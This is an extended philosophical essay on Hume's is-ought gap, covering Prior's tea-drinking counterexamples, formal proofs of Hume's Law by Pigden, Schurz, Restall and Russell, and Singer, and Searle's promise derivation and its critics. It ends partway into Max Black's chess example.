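# Is-ought gaps and hidden normative premises in moral arguments

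## Descriptive premises, moral conclusions and what the gap claims

The is-ought gap is the thesis that no set of purely descriptive premises entails a substantive normative conclusion. Put loosely, facts alone never prove what is good or what anyone ought to do. Philosophers also call it Hume's Law, after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, although they disagree about whether he held it. The thesis concerns arguments of an everyday kind:

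> This vaccine mandate would prevent 400 deaths a year, so the city ought to adopt it.

Suppose a resident has read the same studies as the speaker and accepts the figure of 400. She still opposes the mandate because she thinks a city should not compel anyone to undergo a medical procedure. She has not contradicted herself or got any fact wrong. She rejects the speaker's unstated premise linking the number of deaths prevented to what a city ought to do. Another study of the vaccine would not change her mind, since she already accepts everything it could show.

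### What Hume noticed

Hume's remark comes at the end of Book 3, Part 1, Section 1 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), after a long argument that reason alone does not discover virtue and vice. He reports that in every system of morality he has met, the author begins "in the ordinary way of reasoning", proving that God exists or describing human affairs. Then every sentence suddenly has an "ought" or "ought not" where the earlier ones had "is" and "is not". Readers tend to miss the change. Hume asks authors to acknowledge and explain the new relation that "ought" expresses, and to show how it could be deduced from entirely different relations, which "seems altogether inconceivable" to him. He thought this small amount of attention would overturn all the "vulgar systems of morality".

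According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading is that Hume denied anyone can correctly infer an "ought" from facts alone. Other interpreters think he ruled out only strict proof, or meant only that people could not have first discovered virtue and vice without feelings of approval and disapproval. On that last reading, people can still draw moral conclusions from facts afterwards. Qu's *Laying Down Hume's Law* defends the broadest reading, that Hume ruled out probable inference as well as proof, partly because "deduction" in his day commonly meant inference of any kind.

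The best evidence against the prohibitive readings is Hume's own practice, as the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre pointed out in 1959. Hume argues that the "monkish virtues" of celibacy, fasting and penance are vices because they are harmful and disagreeable to those who have them and to others. That looks like a step from fact to value. Qu answers that Hume also relied on a moral premise, which he nearly states a little earlier, that any mental quality harmful and disagreeable in this way is a vice. MacIntyre had foreseen this answer and dismissed such a premise as "a kind of compressed definition". But Hume presents his account of virtue as a finding from observing which qualities people praise and blame, and such a finding could have turned out false. Qu's position therefore seems stronger. In any case, the thesis could be true even if Hume never held it.

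### The terms

Normative statements evaluate something or express what ought, may or must not be done. Descriptive statements describe how things are without doing either. "The mandate would prevent 400 deaths a year" is descriptive, however much people care about the deaths and even if the true figure is 40. "Most residents think the city ought to adopt the mandate" is also descriptive, because it only reports an opinion, even though it contains the word "ought".

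Some words are hard to classify as descriptive or normative. In *Moral Knowledge by Deduction*, Smithies borrows Gilbert Harman's example of teenagers torturing a cat just for fun. "Torturing" describes what they are doing but may also condemn it, and Smithies invites readers who suspect that it does to substitute "intentionally inflicting suffering". "Coercive" raises the same doubt in debates about mandates. Magnus and Mandle (2014), in *What kind of is-ought gap is there*, put the burden of drawing the distinction on those who believe in the gap, since their thesis depends on it.

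Normative statements can be evaluative, using words such as "good", "cruel" and "unfair", or deontic, saying what someone ought, may or must not do. An evaluative premise does not automatically imply a deontic conclusion. For example, it would be good of someone to give a kidney to a stranger, but hardly anyone thinks she must. The word "wrong" is both evaluative and deontic, because someone who calls an act wrong is evaluating it and also saying that nobody should do it.

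A premise is a statement that an argument relies on to support its conclusion. An argument is valid when its premises entail its conclusion, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Validity does not require true premises. Smithies distinguishes several strengths of "must". "This is red" entails "this is coloured" because of what the words mean, not because of the argument's form, since "this is red, therefore this is square" has the same form and its conclusion does not follow. In a looser sense, "the glass contains water" entails that the glass contains oxygen, because water could not have lacked oxygen, but an ancient scientist who knew the glass contained water could not have deduced this. The logical debate over Hume's Law uses the strict sense, in which an argument is valid by its form alone, and any facts about meanings or chemistry that it relies on must be added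 as further premises.

The qualification "substantive" excludes conclusions that follow regardless of what the moral word means. For example, "Either the city ought to adopt the mandate or it is not the case that it ought to" follows from any premise and gives the city no guidance.

A bridging premise is a normative premise that connects the stated facts to the moral conclusion. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, gives a theological example. "God commands that I do X" does not entail "I ought to do X". To make the inference valid, the believer has to add "If God commands that I do X, then I ought to do X", which seems to be a moral principle. A definition is a borderline case. Someone might say that "ought" simply means "commanded by God", and offer this as a remark about English. Pigden thinks such definitions may properly count as moral, and this looks right for practical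 purposes, because an atheist who believes in duties will dispute the definition just as he would the principle.

The missing piece may not have to be a premise. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered the argument that because Jack is in great pain and you could easily help him, you have a duty to help. He held that neither deduction nor the meaning of the words could justify the conclusion, and that generalising from past cases could not either, since those cases would have to include past duties. He concluded that the argument must rely on a hidden premise or assumption with moral force. Magnus and Mandle reply that he overlooked other kinds of non-deductive inference, which scientists routinely use, for example to infer from observations that unobservable particles exist. A person who sees Nate about to walk into an open pit, and concludes that she ought to warn him, may be following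 a rule of inference that takes her straight from the fact to the duty. One can also write the rule as a premise (roughly, that anybody who notices a person heading for a pit ought to call out, other things being equal), but the conclusions and the risk of error are the same either way.

On their view, the choice is practical. Where everyone agrees about pits, spelling out the premise wastes time Nate does not have. If an onlooker comes from a country where falling into pits brings good luck, writing the premise down gives the two of them something to examine. Vaccine mandates are much more like the second case. Dworkin's elimination gives a good reason to ask for a moral premise whenever people disagree about what follows from the facts, though it may not prove that one is always there.

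### Four theses under one name

Much confusion about the gap comes from failing to distinguish four claims. The logical gap is the thesis already stated, that descriptive premises do not entail substantive normative conclusions. The semantic gap is the claim that nobody can define moral terms in purely descriptive ones. The metaphysical gap is the claim that there are no moral facts among the natural facts, the kind that the sciences study. The epistemic gap is the claim that nobody can get moral knowledge from factual knowledge alone.

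A person can consistently accept the logical gap and reject the others. A health official with a crude theory of ethics might hold that "the city ought to adopt this measure" simply means "this measure would prevent more deaths than any alternative". She rejects the semantic gap because she defines a moral term descriptively. She rejects the metaphysical gap because, on her theory, the city's duty is just a fact about deaths. She also rejects the epistemic gap, because on her theory an epidemiologist who understands the word "ought" and has the figures thereby knows what the city ought to do.

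Yet her step from "this measure would prevent more deaths than any alternative" to "the city ought to adopt this measure" is still not formally valid. An inference from "this measure would bankrupt every hospital" to the same conclusion has the same form and is absurd. To make her argument valid, she must add her definition as a premise, and if Pigden is right to count that premise as moral, the logical gap remains. The logical thesis implies neither the semantic thesis nor the metaphysical one. He thinks that, given some plausible assumptions, the metaphysical thesis implies the other two, and the semantic thesis apparently implies the logical one.

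The logical gap is a modest claim, and people often infer too much from it. Logicians have proved versions of it, but Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of the logician Gillian Russell's book of that title, denies that the proofs show that moral claims are not factual. We cannot deduce substantive claims about the future from claims about the past either, but nobody concludes from this that claims about the future cannot be true. This comparison seems to me to defeat the popular use of Hume's Law as a proof that morality is a matter of taste.

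The same review deals with an objection from supervenience, the widely held view that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect. If so, all the non-moral facts about the city together in some sense fix what it ought to do, but they still do not logically entail it. The claim that if those facts hold, the city has the duty may be necessarily true without being a truth of logic, like "whatever contains water contains oxygen".

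Maguire (2015), in *Grounding the Autonomy of Ethics*, considers the focus on logic a mistake. He argues that the question that matters to philosophers studying the nature of morality is the metaphysical one of whether moral facts hold entirely in virtue of non-moral facts. He thinks they do not. On this view, the 400 deaths prevented by the mandate could not by themselves make it true that the city ought to act. Some moral fact, perhaps that deaths matter, would have to contribute. Our official would disagree, and no theorem about entailment could settle their disagreement.

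The epistemic gap is interesting in large part because it leads to a regress. If every moral conclusion needs a moral premise, then knowing the conclusion requires knowing the premise, which needs support too. The chain either never ends, circles back, or stops at a moral claim that people know without inferring it from anything. Smithies avoids the regress by denying that knowing a moral conclusion always requires knowing a moral premise. He argues that someone who sees teenagers torturing a cat can deduce that they are doing wrong without already knowing a principle about cats. His evidence is that her knowledge of the torture and her knowledge of the wrongdoing depend on each other. If a trusted expert persuades her that the teenagers are acting in a play, she no longer knows that anything wrong is going on. Smithies grants that the deduction is not logically valid, but he holds that deductive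 knowledge does not always require logical validity. For example, someone can deduce that a thing is coloured from the fact that it is red.

Broken promises are a problem for his view. Breaking a promise to rescue a drowning toddler is not wrong, and such exceptions are endless, so it is hard to see how anybody could know a purely factual premise that ruled them all out. He replies that people know endlessly many things they could never list, such as which animals are not in the office. That may be enough to credit the onlooker with knowledge, but it is less useful to the speaker who wants to persuade the resident, since she knows all the facts he does and does not draw his conclusion.

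*Metaethics and the Autonomy of Morality* (McPherson 2008) discusses a narrower epistemic thesis, that non-moral claims are irrelevant to justifying fundamental ethical theories. Someone who holds this thesis can agree that the number of deaths bears on whether to adopt the mandate. She denies only that non-moral facts could show why deaths should count in the first place.

### Three tests of a moral argument

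Given the logical gap, one way to examine a moral argument is to look for its normative premise. How much to require of that premise is a separate question, and there are three obvious levels.

The presence check is the weakest and requires the argument to state at least one normative premise. The vaccine argument fails because its only premise is a forecast of deaths and the word "ought" appears only in the conclusion. The speaker could easily pass by adding "Preventable deaths are bad", which the resident believes as firmly as he does.

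An argument passes the completeness check, which is harder to satisfy, only if its stated premises, including the normative ones, entail the moral conclusion. The vaccine argument fails even with the added premise about preventable deaths, because deaths can be bad without the city having a right to prevent them by compulsion. It passes once the speaker adds "If this mandate would prevent 400 deaths a year, the city ought to adopt it". Other premises would also make the argument complete, and some would be easier to defend, but with this one stated the resident can at least see which sentence she rejects.

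The generality requirement, the strongest of the demands, is that the normative premise must be a general moral principle, not a conditional about one mandate in one city. The speaker could meet it with "A city ought to adopt any measure that would prevent at least 400 deaths a year", but this would commit him to much more than he may have wanted, including a walking-pace speed limit in a large enough city. Particularists would not ask him for a general principle, because they hold that sound moral judgement does not depend on having one. In a case from Smithies that favours their view, a witness to a murder knows that the killing was wrong, though she may be unable to state the principle that separates it from killing in self-defence.

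## Is the gap a law of logic? Prior's counterexamples and the proofs

The is-ought gap is false unless it is restricted to substantive conclusions. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior used little more than the logic of "or" and "not" to show that descriptive premises can entail a sentence in which "ought" contributes to the meaning. Philosophers have since looked for a version of the thesis that avoids his counterexamples, and several have proved one. Their versions differ over what makes a conclusion substantive.

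### Prior's dilemma

Prior's best-known example begins with a harmless fact:

> Tea-drinking is common in England. So either tea-drinking is common in England ...

The argument is valid, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true. The premise is descriptive. If the conclusion is normative, Prior has derived an "ought" from an "is".

Suppose instead that the conclusion is not normative, perhaps because it gives nobody who accepts the premise a reason to shoot anyone. Prior can then use the same sentence as a premise:

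> Tea-drinking is not common in England. But either it is, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid, despite its false first premise, since ruling out one of two alternatives leaves the other. If the "either... or" sentence is not normative, then neither premise is normative, but the conclusion is. So however we classify that sentence, one of the two arguments goes from non-normative premises to a normative conclusion.

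One response to Prior is to call his sentence "mixed" and put it in a third class. Humberstone, in *A Farewell to Fragility*, a 2024 review of Gillian Russell's book, objects that Hume's Law is supposed to block any inference to ethical conclusions from premises outside ethics, so adding a third class misses the point. A practical objection is that an account of the gap that leaves out mixed sentences does not cover the premises people most often fail to state. For example, the vaccine argument's missing premise is "If this mandate would prevent 400 deaths a year, the city ought to adopt it". On the usual logical reading of "if", this is equivalent to "Either the mandate would not prevent 400 deaths a year, or the city ought to adopt it", which has the same form as Prior's sentence.

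Changing the logic does not help much either. Some logicians reject the step from "A or B" and "not A" to B because they require premises to be relevant to conclusions in a stricter sense. Humberstone rebuilds the dilemma without that step, assuming only that the denial of a non-ethical statement is also non-ethical. Let F be a factual statement and E an ethical one. "F or E" follows from F, so Hume's Law requires it to be non-ethical. Its denial, "neither F nor E", must then be non-ethical too. That denial entails "not E", so "not E" and its own denial must also be non-ethical. But the denial of "not E" entails E, so an ethical statement follows from a non-ethical one.

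Another response is to limit the thesis to simple conclusions, whose main operator is "ought". Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, argues that this limit excludes both too much and too little. "Either Jane ought to eat tomato soup, or Ange ought to buy garlic bread" is not simple, yet nobody should be able to derive it from facts alone. And some simple conclusions do follow from facts. Singer borrows an invented verb, "to flurg", which means to do something one ought not to do in front of children. From "Lauren is in front of children" it follows that Lauren ought not to flurg, though she learns nothing from this about which acts to avoid.

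### Replacing the moral words

Pigden noticed in 1989 that Prior's trick is not specific to morality. We can also infer from "Tea-drinking is common in England" that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Hedgehogs appear only in the conclusion, but we learn nothing about them from the argument. The example threatens the old idea that logic is conservative, meaning that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that is not in its premises.

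He therefore restated that idea and proved the restatement. If a non-logical word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, replacing it with any other word of the same grammatical type leaves the argument valid. Pigden calls such a word vacuous relative to that inference. In the first tea argument, the words about shooting New Zealanders are vacuous, as the hedgehog substitution shows. In the second, they appear in a premise, and they are not vacuous. If we change that premise to "either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" but keep the conclusion, the argument is no longer valid. So the second argument has a moral premise. Pigden avoids both horns of the dilemma because the same sentence can count as moral in one argument and not in another.

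Pigden's proof does not apply to logical words such as "not" and "all", and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, treats "ought" as one of them. In standard deontic logic, "if it ought to be that q, then it is permissible that q" follows from any premise, but replacing "permissible" with "forbidden" makes the inference invalid. Pigden therefore has to deny that deontic logic is genuine logic, which many logicians would be reluctant to accept.

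Gerhard Schurz avoided it in a 1997 book. He treated "ought" as a logical word and looked at what falls under it. As Pigden explains the result, the first tea argument stays valid if we replace the shooting of New Zealanders with their being praised and pampered, so the content of the supposed duty is irrelevant to the inference. The second argument's premises include an "ought", so they are not purely descriptive. Schurz proved for a broad class of logics that whenever purely descriptive premises entail a conclusion containing "ought", everything under the "ought" is irrelevant in this way. His theorem covers mixed conclusions as well as purely normative ones.

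Schurz needs a list of normative expressions before he can start. Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume’s Law* (2022), considers this unfortunate because defenders and critics of the gap often disagree about which expressions belong on the list. For example, if "torturing" and "coercive" are descriptive, many more arguments count as attempts to cross the gap than if they are not.

### Changing the ideals

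Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, start from possible worlds rather than vocabulary. Deontic logicians commonly represent obligation with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, and treat some of these worlds as morally ideal. "A ought to be the case" is true when A is true at every ideal world. Changing which worlds are ideal may change what people ought to do, but it doesn't change how much tea the English drink.

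On Restall and Russell's definitions, a descriptive sentence stays true through any such change. A normative sentence is fragile, meaning that in every model where it is true, some change of ideal worlds or some addition of further worlds would make it false. Prior's mixed sentence is neither descriptive nor normative. Where tea-drinking is common, no change of ideal worlds makes the sentence false, so it is not normative. Where tea-drinking is rare and the sentence is true only because of the duty to shoot New Zealanders, a change of ideal worlds does make it false, so it is not descriptive. The first tea argument's conclusion is therefore not normative, and the second argument's premises are not all descriptive.

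Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, shows that this solution leaves out ordinary moral sentences such as "Every citizen ought to vote." That sentence amounts to saying of each person that either she is not a citizen or she ought to vote. It has the same structure as Prior's sentence, so it too is neither descriptive nor normative on these definitions. The same is true of "No student may cheat." A satisfactory version of Hume's Law would cover such sentences.

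Singer classifies every sentence as either normative or non-normative. He evaluates sentences relative to a world and a set of norms, and counts a sentence as non-normative if changing the norms while keeping the world fixed never changes whether it is true. "Every citizen ought to vote" and Prior's mixed sentence are both normative by this test, so descriptive premises sometimes entail normative sentences. Singer claims that the normative part of such a conclusion never gives us any information about the situations in which the premises are true.

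To prove this, suppose some consistent, non-normative premises entail a conclusion C. Then C is true at every pair where the premises are true, so "the premises and C" is true at exactly the same pairs as the premises alone. Since the premises do not depend on the norms, the combination does not either.

Singer applies this to Rachel, who is undecided about whether to donate to charity. Her state of mind leaves open at least one pair in which the norms require her to donate and another in which they permit her not to. If she accepts the factual premises of an argument, they and anything they entail are true at both pairs, so she remains undecided. If she rejects a premise, the argument gives her no reason to change her mind.

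Singer thinks we must choose between the two approaches. No account can sort every sentence into two fixed classes and also block every inference from one class to the other, because Prior's dilemma would refute it. Restall and Russell left some sentences unclassified, whereas Singer allowed harmless inferences from one class to the other. His choice is better for anyone assessing real arguments, since it still classifies bridging premises as normative.

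### Russell's theorem

In her 2022 article, and at book length in 2023, Russell kept the shifting ideals and abandoned fragility. Her logic for Hume's Law uses models of the form ⟨W, S, @, I⟩:

- W is a non-empty set of worlds.
- S is a non-empty subset of W, containing the ideal worlds, which Russell calls "superb".
- @ is the actual world, one of those in W.
- I settles which basic sentences are true at which worlds.

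Oφ ("it ought to be that φ") is true when φ is true at every world in S. Pφ ("it is permissible that φ") is true when φ is true at some world in S. A sentence is true in a model if it is true at @. A set of premises Γ entails φ, written Γ ⊨ φ, when φ is true in every model where all of Γ is true.

One model is an S-shift of another if they share W, @ and I, so that they can differ only in which worlds are ideal. A sentence is normative if an S-shift can break it, meaning that it is true in at least one model and false in some S-shift of that model. Fragility required this of every model in which the sentence is true, and breakability requires it of only one. The same definition applies to a set of premises taken together. The theorem is then:

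> Let Γ be a set of premises that is not normative, and let φ be a normative sentence. Then Γ ⊭ φ, unless φ is true in every S-shift of every model of Γ.

To prove it, suppose the "unless" clause does not hold. Then some model M, in which Γ is true, has an S-shift N in which φ is false. Γ is not normative, so it is still true in N. N has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

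Two worlds are enough to see this happen. Let A be "the city has a vaccine mandate". A is true at w₁, which is the actual world, and false at w₂. The ideal worlds can be w₁ alone, both worlds, or w₂ alone:

| Ideal worlds (S) | A | OA: the city ought to have a mandate | PA: a mandate is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| {w₁} | true | true | true |
| {w₁, w₂} | true | false | true |
| {w₂} | true | false | false |

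The city has its mandate in every row, because A depends only on the actual world. In the first row, it also ought to have one. If we change the ideal set to {w₂}, A remains true but OA becomes false, so A does not entail OA. PA is also false in the last row, so A does not entail PA either, and the city can have a mandate without being allowed to have one.

The vaccine argument fails in the same model. Suppose that at both worlds the mandate would prevent 400 deaths a year. If w₂ is the only ideal world, the forecast is correct but the city has no duty to adopt the mandate.

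Russell handles both tea arguments with the same definitions. In the first, the premise is not normative, but the conclusion is, because a shift can make it false in models where tea-drinking is rare. In any model where the premise is true, however, tea-drinking is common, so the conclusion remains true under every shift and the "unless" clause applies. In the second argument, the premises are normative as a set. In one model, tea-drinking is rare, and all New Zealanders are shot in every ideal world but not in the actual world. Both premises are true in this model, but making the actual world ideal makes the "either... or" premise false. The theorem allows the inference because its premises are normative.

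The "unless" clause covers more than these examples suggest. When the premises are not normative, it holds exactly when they entail the conclusion. If they entail it, every shift of a model of the premises keeps them true and so keeps the conclusion true. Conversely, every model counts as a shift of itself, so a conclusion true in all the shifts is true in all the models of the premises. Russell's theorem is therefore useful as a description of when facts entail normative sentences, not as a list of conclusions they can never entail. Facts entail a normative sentence only if, given those facts, the sentence would be true whatever the ideals were. This is very close to what Singer proved, and it gives "substantive" a fairly exact meaning.

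Russell arrived at the clause by thinking about "I". The philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods who know every truth that can be stated without words such as "I" and "here", but neither knows which one he is. A god normally can't deduce anything about himself from such truths. But if all gods live on mountains, each can deduce "If I am a god, I live on a mountain", because changing who is speaking would make no difference. The clause allows exceptions to Hume's Law for the same reason.

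A similar barrier separates particular statements from universal ones. Burgess and Maclean were Cambridge spies who fled to Russia. In a model that contains only those two spies, "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is true. Adding Blunt and Cairncross, who did not flee, makes that statement false, but "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia" remains true. Russell defines universal statements as those that can be made false by adding individuals, and derives both barriers from one general theorem. Prior's trick works here too, since "Moore was an Apostle" entails "either Moore was an Apostle or all the Cambridge spies were".

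The two barriers differ in how negation affects them. Adding individuals can falsify "all the spies fled" but cannot falsify "not all the spies fled", so the denial of a universal statement need not be universal. A shift of ideals, however, can always be reversed, so the denial of a normative statement is always normative.

### Abilities, necessities and supervenience

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that this principle seems to refute Hume's Law, because it allows a conclusion about duty to follow from a fact about ability. If "the city ought to vaccinate everyone by Friday" entails that it can, then "the city cannot vaccinate everyone by Friday" entails that it is not the case that it ought to.

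One could reply that a denial of duty is not normative, just as "not all the spies fled" is not universal. Russell rejects this reply because related principles raise the same problem without any negation. In her logic, for example, "necessarily p" entails "it is permissible that p". She accepts Mavrodes's argument as valid and applies the "unless" clause to it. If something is impossible, it happens at no world in W. S contains only worlds from W, so no choice of ideal worlds could make it obligatory.

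Her treatment is tidy, but it works because her models require the ideal worlds to be possible, which builds in "ought implies can". Someone who thinks a bankrupt debtor still ought to repay what he cannot would not accept that requirement. On Pigden's stricter view of logic, the speaker has to state "ought implies can" as a premise, and someone who disagrees can then reject it openly. The stricter view is more useful for examining an argument between people who disagree.

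Vranas raised a related objection to Restall and Russell, that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". If A is true at every possible world, it is true at all the morally satisfactory ones. On their definitions the premise is descriptive, because changing which worlds are satisfactory cannot affect it, and the conclusion is normative, because adding worlds can make it false. Their general theorem was sound, but they had derived Hume's Law from it using a lemma that fails once the language includes "necessary". Schurz objected for similar reasons that their proof did not cover arguments combining necessity with obligation. Russell suggested to Vranas that a morally satisfactory world might not have to be possible, but he found this implausible. Her later theorem does not need the suggestion. If A is true at every world, "A is obligatory" is true whichever worlds are ideal, so the "unless"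 clause applies again. The entailed duties are peculiar, such as an obligation that two and two make four, and nobody could fail to meet them.

Supervenience, the view that moral differences require non-moral ones, is harder to assess. Pigden replied that such a link, even if necessary, is not a truth of logic. But a formal proof has to specify which combinations of facts and norms count as possible, and Woods and Maguire show in *Model Theory, Hume’s Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory* (2017) that this can bring supervenience back in. Under a strong version of supervenience, Singer could pair each world with only one set of norms, so a full description of a world would entail what everyone in it ought to do. Singer's test for normativity would no longer work, because there would be no other norms to pair with the same world.

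Woods and Maguire concede that a weaker version is harmless. Perhaps no two situations that could really exist differ only morally, but we can still coherently conceive of such a pair, and Singer's proof can use these conceivable combinations. This fits Pigden's reply, because someone who gets the moral facts wrong may be describing something impossible without contradicting herself.

### Do the proofs assume an ethical theory?

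Woods and Maguire's objection to Singer, and to Restall and Russell, goes well beyond supervenience. They argue that nobody can decide which combinations of facts and norms to allow without taking sides in ethics. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, for example, hold that some moral claims are conceptual truths, among them that it is wrong to torture people merely because they have inconvenienced you. If they are right, every admissible set of norms includes this claim, so no change of norms can make it false, and Singer's definition counts it as non-normative. Together with the fact that Bob has done nothing to you except inconvenience you, which Singer also counts as non-normative, the claim entails that torturing him for it would be wrong.

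The definitions can also err by counting seemingly descriptive sentences as normative. John Searle held that the meaning of "promise" ties certain utterances to obligations. If he is right, Singer's test counts the report that someone uttered the words as normative, so Singer's theorem still holds, even though Searle meant his view to refute Hume's Law. Woods and Maguire add that one could pair worlds with octopuses instead of norms and prove a "world-octopus gap" in the same way. Such a result bears on ethics only if its definition of "normative" picks out the right sentences.

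Their article predates Russell's newer theorem, but the objection seems to apply to it too. If no world that contains torture for inconvenience could count as ideal, no S-shift can break "nobody ought to be tortured for being inconvenient", and the sentence is not normative by her definition. Russell partly anticipates this difficulty when she discusses rival logics of necessity. She observes that changing the logic also changes which sentences fall into which class, and that the main danger is an implausible classification, not a false theorem. Russell has to choose which models to allow, just as Schurz has to choose a list of normative words.

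Woods and Maguire exempt Pigden and Schurz from their criticism, because their theorems do not depend on a definition of the ethical. They also accept that the model-based proofs establish a purely logical gap, in which any choice of ideals is allowed, but they find this gap "rather uninteresting". They are right that it cannot refute Searle or Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, but it is the right gap for checking arguments. A speaker who believes that "torturing inconvenient people is wrong" is a conceptual truth loses nothing by stating it as a premise, and an opponent can then say whether she agrees.

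According to Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought*, many philosophers think the gap supports non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are not fully true or false but express emotions or issue commands. Yet in Russell's models, "the city ought to adopt the mandate" is true or false just as "tea-drinking is common" is. Singer borrows his pairs of worlds and norms from Allan Gibbard, who used them to defend the theory that moral language expresses attitudes. But Singer's proof works equally well on theories that treat moral standards as part of the world.

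The proofs leave open whether facts can support a moral conclusion without entailing it. Singer's proof relies on the fact that a valid conclusion never goes beyond its premises, but non-deductive conclusions do. The forecast of 400 deaths prevented might therefore be strong evidence that the city ought to act, without entailing that it ought to. Singer does not think a general law could rule this out, since one could always invent a non-deductive logic that permits the step from "snow is white" to "Rachel ought to donate to charity". Each kind of non-deductive inference needs a separate argument about whether it can properly take anyone from facts to duties.

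## Attempts to derive an ought from promises, beliefs and loaded words

Prior's counterexamples relied on "or" and "not", but other critics of Hume's Law rely on the meanings of ordinary words such as "promise", "should" and "cruel". Most of their arguments are not valid by form alone, so the theorems of Schurz and Russell do not refute them. These arguments raise the further question of whether facts and definitions together are enough to establish what someone ought to do.

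### Jones's promise

The best-known attempt comes from Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*. It has five steps:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay.
3. So Jones has undertaken an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under that obligation.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

Searle adds further premises between the steps, all of which he regards as factual or true by definition. He gets from the words to the promise by adding that anyone who says them in the right conditions makes a promise, and that the conditions were right. For example, Jones and Smith were conscious and spoke English, and Jones was not joking, hypnotised or acting in a play. He gets from the promise to the undertaking by adding that promising, by definition, involves undertaking an obligation, which distinguishes it from announcing an intention. The last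 two steps hold only if other things are equal. Smith might release Jones, so that Jones undertook an obligation but is no longer under it. Or Jones might still be under it but have a more pressing obligation to somebody else.

The conclusion is that Jones ought to pay, "period", whatever he wants. Searle explains this with a theory of institutional facts, which Jedynak (1967) summarises for Polish readers in *Artykuły o treści etycznej w «The Philosophical Review»*. "Jones is tall" would be true without any human institutions, but "Jones got married" is true only because rules make certain acts count as getting married. Promising is also an institution, and Searle thinks that within an institution, facts can entail obligations.

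James and Judith Thomson (1964), in *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'*, attacked the last two steps. "Other things are equal" can mean that nobody considering the case knows of a reason why Jones should not pay, or that no such reason exists. According to Jedynak, the Thomsons argued that the conclusion follows only in the second sense, and that claiming no such reason exists involves an evaluation. They compared the case to a ring that looks and weighs like gold, carries a jeweller's mark and came from a jeweller's shop. The owner is entitled to call it gold, but could still be wrong.

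Searle had a fallback ready, moving the phrase into the conclusion so that it read "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay." Pigden, in a chapter on Hume and promising, accepts that such a conclusion would still be substantive and moral. "You ought to obey the sovereign's commands" is also conditional, since it tells people what to do only if the sovereign commands something, yet it is plainly contentious. The Thomsons' objection therefore does very little damage to Searle's argument.

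A more serious objection is that Searle assumed from the start that people ought to keep their promises. Searle replied that this principle is true by definition, like "triangles have three sides", and that philosophers miss this because they confuse two questions. One is whether a society ought to have the institution of promising at all, which is an open question. The other is whether people within that institution ought to keep their promises. Searle argued that calling something a promise already means accepting that, exceptions aside, the person who made it ought to keep it.

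Pigden finds a good reason for doubting this in R. M. Hare's *The Promising Game* (1964), which points out that a person can understand promising perfectly well and still reject it. His example is the radical William Godwin, who wrote *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). Godwin thought that what people promise to do is nearly always already right or wrong. If it is right, they ought to do it anyway, and if it is wrong, having promised is no excuse. He concluded that a promise as such creates no obligation. This opinion is eccentric, but Godwin knew what a promise was, whereas someone who thinks that triangles have four sides does not know what a triangle is.

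Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, explains why the principle that promises create obligations can look empty. Some speakers might call something a promise only if it created an obligation. For them the principle is true by definition, but they cannot tell from Jones's words and circumstances alone that he promised. Other speakers might call it a promise whenever someone says the words in the right conditions. They can easily tell that Jones promised, but when they say that he ought to keep his promise, they are making a real claim about what people in those conditions ought to do. Searle needs a promise that anyone can verify and an obligation that follows automatically, and he seems to get both only by using "promise" in two senses. Sikora (1975) uses the word in the first sense, accepting that a promise entails at least a prima facie obligation but denying that purely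 factual grounds can establish that someone has promised.

Searle answers critics who call "Jones promised" evaluative by arguing that it follows from objective facts about what Jones said and what the words mean. If it is evaluative, then an evaluative statement follows from facts, which is what the critics deny. Flew replies that facts about meaning establish only what a community calls a promise. He compares words such as "infidel". An atheist can agree that he meets the believers' conditions for being an infidel without accepting that anything is wrong with him. Flew thinks that speakers take on the norm when they use such a word without reservation. Godwin is a problem for this part of Flew's account, because he writes "I have promised" without any reservation and still denies the obligation. The norm seems to belong in the principle that people ought to keep promises rather than in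 the word.

Pigden supports this diagnosis with the example of duelling, an institution that has died out. In 1829 Lord Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then Prime Minister, of scheming to introduce Popery, and would not apologise. Wellington challenged him to a duel. Under the rules that gentlemen followed, the challenge obliged Winchilsea to fight or apologise, so steps like Searle's lead to the conclusion that he ought to have done one or the other. Many people at the time thought duelling barbaric, and they could deny this conclusion without misunderstanding what a challenge was. Searle later argued that nobody can have an obligation without in some sense consenting to it, and Winchilsea had not consented. Pigden replies that people throughout history have thought themselves bound to parents and princes they never chose. The argument would fail even with consent. A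 gentleman who had joined a duelling club and signed its rules would have consented, but it would still be doubtful whether he morally ought to shoot anyone.

On Pigden's view, Jones's words entail only that, according to the rules of promising, he ought to pay. Similarly, when Carlsen puts Anand in check, according to the rules of chess, Anand ought to move his king, block the attack or take the attacking piece. The rules require this whatever Anand wants, so Searle can be right that Jones's duty does not depend on his desires without having reached a moral conclusion. "According to the rules of promising, Jones ought to pay" is a descriptive statement, like "Most residents think the city ought to adopt the mandate". To derive a moral ought from it, we must add the premise that people morally ought to do what the rules of promising require. Nearly everybody believes this, which is probably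 why the derivation is persuasive. *The Varieties of Normativity* quotes Searle's admission that whether the whole institution of promising is good or evil is a further question.

### Fischer's queen

In the same year as Searle, the philosopher Max Black published *The Gap between "Is" and "Should"*. His argument, as Jedynak reports it, has two premises:

1. Fischer wants to checkmate Botvinnik.
2. The only way to do so is to move the queen.
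3. So Fischer should move the queen.

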